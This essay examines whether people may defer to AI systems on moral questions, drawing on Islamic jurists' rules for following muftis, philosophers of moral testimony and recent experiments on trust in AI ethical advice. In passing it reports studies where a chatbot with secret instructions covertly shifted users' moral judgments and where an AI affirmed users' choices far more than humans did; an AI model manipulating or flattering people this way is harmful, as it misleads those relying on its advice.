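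Suppose a woman's father has dementia. Six years ago, when he was well, he asked her never to put him in a care home. He now wanders out at night, and she is exhausted. She describes this to an AI system, which advises her to move him, and in April she does. In October, a new version of the system answers the same question by advising her to respect his earlier wish and keep him at home.

### Is it wrong to take someone's word on a moral question?

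In philosophy, moral deference means believing that an act is right or wrong because someone else says so. In an example from *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013), you wonder whether you may eat meat, ask a friend and simply trust her answer. It seems odd to take her word on whether eating animals is wrong, but not on whether they can suffer.

McGrath (2011) argues in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* that this oddity is a problem for people who believe in moral facts. If some of those facts are hard to discover, we would expect some people to know them better than others, and the rest of us to rely on those people as we rely on physicists.

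Hills thinks that deference leaves out moral understanding, which she describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands why an act is right can follow an explanation, give it in her own words, and work out what to do in a similar case. If the daughter knows only that she should move her father, she can't tell whether the advice would change if he wandered once a month. Hills also holds that an act has moral worth only when someone does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but his act lacks moral worth.

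Still, Hills accepts that some people judge so badly that they should do as a better judge tells them. She discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is poor at recognising the less obvious cases. Jones thinks he should take women's word about what is sexist.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further. In the abstract of *Moral Deference*, he argues that we have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. Deferring to an expert who is more likely to be right reduces that risk, so it can be admirable and even required. He explains the discomfort by the emotions that usually accompany moral judgments. These respond to what is bad about an act, such as the pain it causes, and someone who has only heard that the act is wrong may not feel them.

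Enoch's argument seems stronger when someone else will bear the consequences. The father has more at stake in where he lives than in whether his daughter's decision has moral worth. But the argument applies only if her adviser judges better than she does. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes suspicion of moral deference to its resemblance to deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If the AI system is no better placed than the daughter, Enoch's argument gives her no reason to defer.

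This dispute resembles the jurists' distinction between creed and law, although the comparison is an extrapolation that Hills does not make. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi barred taqlid on the plainest duties and allowed it on inferred details. Hills reports a similar point by Paulina Sliwa, that some of the troubling examples involve people who don't know whether killing the innocent is wrong. Their ignorance is alarming, but Sliwa sees nothing wrong with their asking someone in order to learn.

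An adviser can also share reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that such cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding, which makes it a secular counterpart to ittiba'. Sharing reasons may work better in ethics than it did in law. The woman who married without her guardian would have needed years of training to weigh two readings of the Qur'an, but the daughter needs no Arabic to consider whether a healthy man's wish was meant to cover dangers he had not imagined. Al-Ghazali's argument that farming would stop if everyone had to train as a jurist therefore gives her much less excuse for not thinking the question through.

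### How people respond to AI moral advice

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice on twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column, with the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had published there. They had shown GPT-4 one of his replies as a model of style. In a pilot with a planned 187 participants, including scholars, clergy and business students, those who compared the two without knowing their sources chose the AI's advice 57 percent of the time.

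The main experiment had 642 participants in three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas and chose the AI as their preferred adviser in 27.4 percent of cases. The second read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and chose the AI's in 46.8 percent. The third read the advice without labels and chose the AI's in 53.7 percent. The jump between the first two groups is hard to interpret because the researchers asked one which adviser they preferred and the other which advice was more useful. The effect of the labels, which lowered the AI's share by about seven points, is clearer.

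In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), some of the 572 participants acted as advisers. The others decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 in real money between themselves and a malaria charity, after chatting with ChatGPT-5.5, chatting with another participant, or getting no advice. They rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, who were ordinary participants and wrote about 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. But the differences in average donations were not statistically significant, with £25.80 given after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none.

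Hypothetical judgments seem easier to change. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30 percent of participants reversed their judgment after reading an AI's counterargument. The dilemmas involved sacrificing one person to save several, a choice few people ever face.

It matters whether people who change their minds on an AI's advice are weighing its reasons or just deferring to it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this in three studies of everyday dilemmas. In one, participants trusted human advisers more but found AI advice equally persuasive. In another, the AI first gave either sensible advice or inappropriate, rambling advice, but this did not affect how persuasive its later advice was. In the last, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than a bare recommendation, though absurd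 reasons seemed to put people off.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment with a fairly small sample and a partly different result. AI recommendations that came with reasons swayed moral choices about as much as pressure from other people did, while unexplained ones had less effect. The researchers staged the AI's part, which may partly explain why the result differs.

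Landes and colleagues' finding about past performance matters most for the jurists' rules, which require a layperson to find out whether a mufti is competent before relying on him. Participants in their study had just watched an adviser perform badly and still gave its next answer as much weight. People may not notice themselves doing this. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often said they distrusted a robot's morals, and none reported following it blindly.

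### Turning the jurists' rules into conditions

Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) is the closest published counterpart to the jurists' rules. Lange rejects the view that a user should replace her own reasons with the output of a reliably superior system. On that view, mixing in her weaker judgment would only lower her accuracy. He objects partly because AI systems show few signs of failure, such as hesitation, and users may assume that a system has already considered whatever they know.

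Lange thinks the user should treat the system's output as a weighty reason to combine with her own. On his account, the user should normally defer to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or revisit that deference if the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence of bias or repeated error, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if she has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange is writing about factual expertise such as medical diagnosis, so applying his conditions to moral advice is a further step.

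Muslim jurists treated DNA tests similarly. Ahmad reports that in 2002 the Muslim World League's council in Mecca accepted the tests as nearly certain but said they should support the established ways of proving paternity, not replace them.

The table lists seven conditions drawn from the jurists and the nearest published proposal about AI. Every application to the daughter's case is an extrapolation.

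| Condition | Nearest published proposal about AI |
|---|---|
| The adviser is competent in this area | Lange: do not defer outside the validated area |
| People able to judge vouch for the adviser | Ahmad: jurists should review updates to Islamic chatbots |
| The adviser admits ignorance | Atif and colleagues: a model should decline religious questions when unsure |
| The follower hears when advice is withdrawn | Extrapolation. Ahmad asks only for ways to correct errors |
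| The follower asks again when the case recurs | Extrapolation |
| Someone answers for harm | Ahmad: users of Islamic chatbots need a way to contest answers |
| The follower uses her own knowledge of the facts | Lange: new evidence can override deference |

**Competence in the area.** Experts can test a system on some parts of the daughter's question, such as the course of dementia, the risks of wandering and the legal force of earlier wishes. Good answers to these do not show that the system can also judge whether the father's wish outweighs his present safety, which is a different kind of question. *Limitations of Computational Morality* draws a related contrast between cancer detection systems, which people can test for safety, and chatbots, which serve as partners, therapists and advisers at once. Meincke and colleagues' participants rated how useful the advice was, but useful advice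 can still be wrong. The daughter has better grounds for relying on the system about wandering than about her father's wish.

Ibn al-Salah ignored recommendations from people who could not recognise expertise. That standard would rule out most user ratings of AI moral advice. Maier and colleagues also found that the more participants thought an adviser agreed with them, the less manipulative they judged it to be, which is another reason to distrust user ratings. Nurses, social workers and ethicists who have seen the effects of manipulation could give better testimony, if they reviewed many of a system's answers and were not paid by its developer. Meincke and colleagues made a modest start with a pilot in which eleven experts compared advice from the two sources. The experts chose the AI's advice 55.5 percent of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference.

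**Admitting ignorance.** Atif and colleagues quote a jurists' proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has half of knowledge. They also found that instructing a model to admit ignorance can have the opposite effect. When they added sterner warnings to their instructions, the Arabic-centred model Fanar declined only 4 percent of the English questions, down from 25 percent. This was a small test of a model from early 2025, but it suggests that telling a model to admit ignorance doesn't ensure that it will.

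A moral adviser also has to distinguish missing facts from real disagreement. An adviser who says "I don't know how advanced his dementia is" is asking the daughter for a fact, while one who says "Thoughtful people disagree about whether his earlier wish still binds you" is warning her that more facts may not settle the matter. Jurists drew a similar distinction between decisive and probable proof. If the system says only "move him", she can't tell whether it lacks a fact or whether thoughtful people disagree.

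**Withdrawn advice.** The October answer may not be a change of mind like a mufti's. A mufti who reverses a ruling has decided that his earlier view was wrong, whereas the developer has released a new model and may never have considered the question. The update might not even have caused the difference. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so the April version might have given the October answer on another day. If both versions are still available, the daughter can ask each the question several times. If either gives both answers, she can learn little from the October reply.

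If the change is consistent, she can ask, as Ibn al-Qayyim did, whether the adviser found an error or merely came to prefer another view. If the new answer includes a relevant fact she can confirm by telephone, such as that the council provides night carers, she has good reason to reconsider. If it simply gives more weight to the father's wish, both opinions are debatable and he has already moved. It is then more sensible to follow the Hanbalis who let a couple stay married after their mufti changed his mind, since a second move could distress the father. But she can end his stay more easily than a wife can undo a marriage, so she should keep it under review.

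A developer that keeps conversations could notify users, as a mufti must, but it would have to work out which old answers an update contradicts. Some people would also not want a company to keep a record of their family troubles. A duty to publish the known faults of each version would be more practical. If tests showed that the April version tended to agree with whatever tired carers seemed to want, the daughter could read that and reconsider.

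**Asking again.** Al-Nawawi preferred the view that a layperson need not repeat her question, because she may presume her mufti still holds his opinion. The daughter can't presume this about a system that changes without notice. When the care home asks her to renew the contract, or her father's condition changes, she should ask again and include the new facts. But she should not keep asking until she gets the answer she wants, just as jurists forbade people to collect the easiest ruling from each school. This is easier to do with a chatbot, which can produce another answer in seconds, so she would do well to decide beforehand what kind of reason would change her mind.

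**Answering for harm.** According to *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people want to question someone after a moral failure, hear an explanation and hold that person responsible. If the father falls in the care home, the company behind the AI might have to pay, but it is unlikely to explain to his relatives why he was there. It could also argue, as al-Nawawi did, that advice compels nobody, though that argument is weaker for a company that invites people to rely on its product. The daughter can partly meet this condition by first talking to her father's doctor or a social worker, who both have to answer for what they tell her.

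She remembers that her father made his request after visiting his brother in a crowded, dirty home that has since closed. He may have been objecting to that place rather than to care homes in general. If she doesn't tell the AI this, even an excellent answer may not fit her case, just as a correct fatwa doesn't fit a case whose facts were misstated in the question. A general feeling of guilt is weaker evidence, because she would probably feel some guilt whatever she did.

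How the daughter describes the situation also matters. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the AI affirmed what the user was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials, but when it suggested an amount to participants, the average was £36.70. If the daughter writes that she can't go on, the AI may simply endorse her wish to move her father. She could also describe the same facts as her brother would if he wanted their father at home. If the advice changes, the AI was adapting to the person asking, and its advice should count for little.

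### Where the comparison breaks down

Muftis interpret a law that they and their questioners both accept. A Hanafi and a Shafi'i may disagree about a marriage, but both can consult Qur'an 2:230. The daughter and her AI system may share no such text. Cholbi argues that no test of moral expertise is independent of moral theory, which would make even the choice of adviser depend on contested views. Someone who cares only about welfare would vouch for different advisers than someone who thinks promises bind even when keeping them does harm.

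This weakens attestation more than any other condition. It may also lead people to choose advisers by shared values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. Participants most often wanted to consult the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision, choosing it 40 percent of the time, 8 percentage points more than an adviser that matched them on both. They were not simply looking for agreement, but they still chose by shared values, whereas jurists would have told them to choose by the adviser's learning.

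Jurists also disputed their sources, as the Zahiris did when they rejected analogy, but the difference largely remains because all of them held that God had spoken and that the Qur'an recorded it. There is some secular common ground too, since nearly everyone agrees that the father's suffering matters and that his daughter should not lie to him. Advice that follows from these points is easier to defend than advice about whether his past wish matters more than his present safety, which is what she most wants to know.

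Islamic law also excused a layperson who followed a mistaken mufti, because it had commanded her to ask one. People who ask a chatbot are under no comparable command. Reasonable mistakes can still be excused, as al-Ghazali excused the father who took his sick child to a physician, but someone who followed a chatbot's advice would first have to show that relying on it was reasonable.

Uprightness has no clear counterpart in a model either. A mufti who misreported his reasoning had reason to fear God's judgment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that a model, unlike a person, has no life of its own for its moral decisions to affect. It is also hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

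Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority even if it is not an expert. To use a comparison that is not from their abstract, people can trust a thermometer without asking whether it is honest, because they can check it against boiling water. If an AI system could earn trust in the same way, its lack of character would matter less. But hard moral cases have no such check, so the user still depends on the honesty of whoever built and instructed the system.

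She may be unable to detect dishonesty. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios and then discussed some of them with a chatbot that had secret instructions to shift their judgments. Their ratings moved in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and had moved further two weeks later. They did not notice that the chatbot was trying to sway them, and found it no less likable or convincing than a neutral one. The sample was small, but the result suggests that people may not be able to tell whether an adviser is upright by talking to it.

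Another problem arises when many people rely on the same AI system. Suppose a thousand families face the daughter's question, and any adviser has a one-in-ten chance of getting this kind of case wrong. If each family asks a different, independent adviser, about a hundred get bad advice. If they all ask one system that answers everyone alike, there is a one-in-ten chance that all thousand get bad advice, and otherwise none do. The average is the same, but when the single system is wrong, no family hears of a neighbour who was told something else. Asking a second copy of the system doesn't help, because both copies are wrong in the same one case in ten, whereas two independent advisers are both wrong in only one case in a hundred.

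Real advisers are never fully independent, and a leading marja' could also guide millions. But rival jurists could read his arguments and publicly dispute them, whereas nobody else sees most of what a chatbot tells its users. Maier and colleagues observe that even small systematic differences in AI advice could change behaviour across a population. Their experiment found no significant change in donations, so this remains a risk rather than an established effect.

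A defender of the comparison can reply that many of the jurists' rules concern the follower. She must choose her adviser carefully, state the facts truthfully, avoid asking around for the easiest answer and notice when the advice does not fit her case. These duties do not depend on revelation or the adviser's character, so the daughter has them whether she asks a mufti, a doctor or a machine.

The reply is right about her conduct, but it does not show that she may defer to the system. One of the follower's duties was to refuse unqualified advisers. When a town had no competent mufti, al-Nawawi told the layperson to travel to another town, not to question an incompetent one more carefully. The daughter can use the system to learn about dementia and to find considerations she has missed. But she has no good evidence that it is qualified to judge whether her father's wish still binds her. She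 should think that through herself, with people who knew him when he made the wish.
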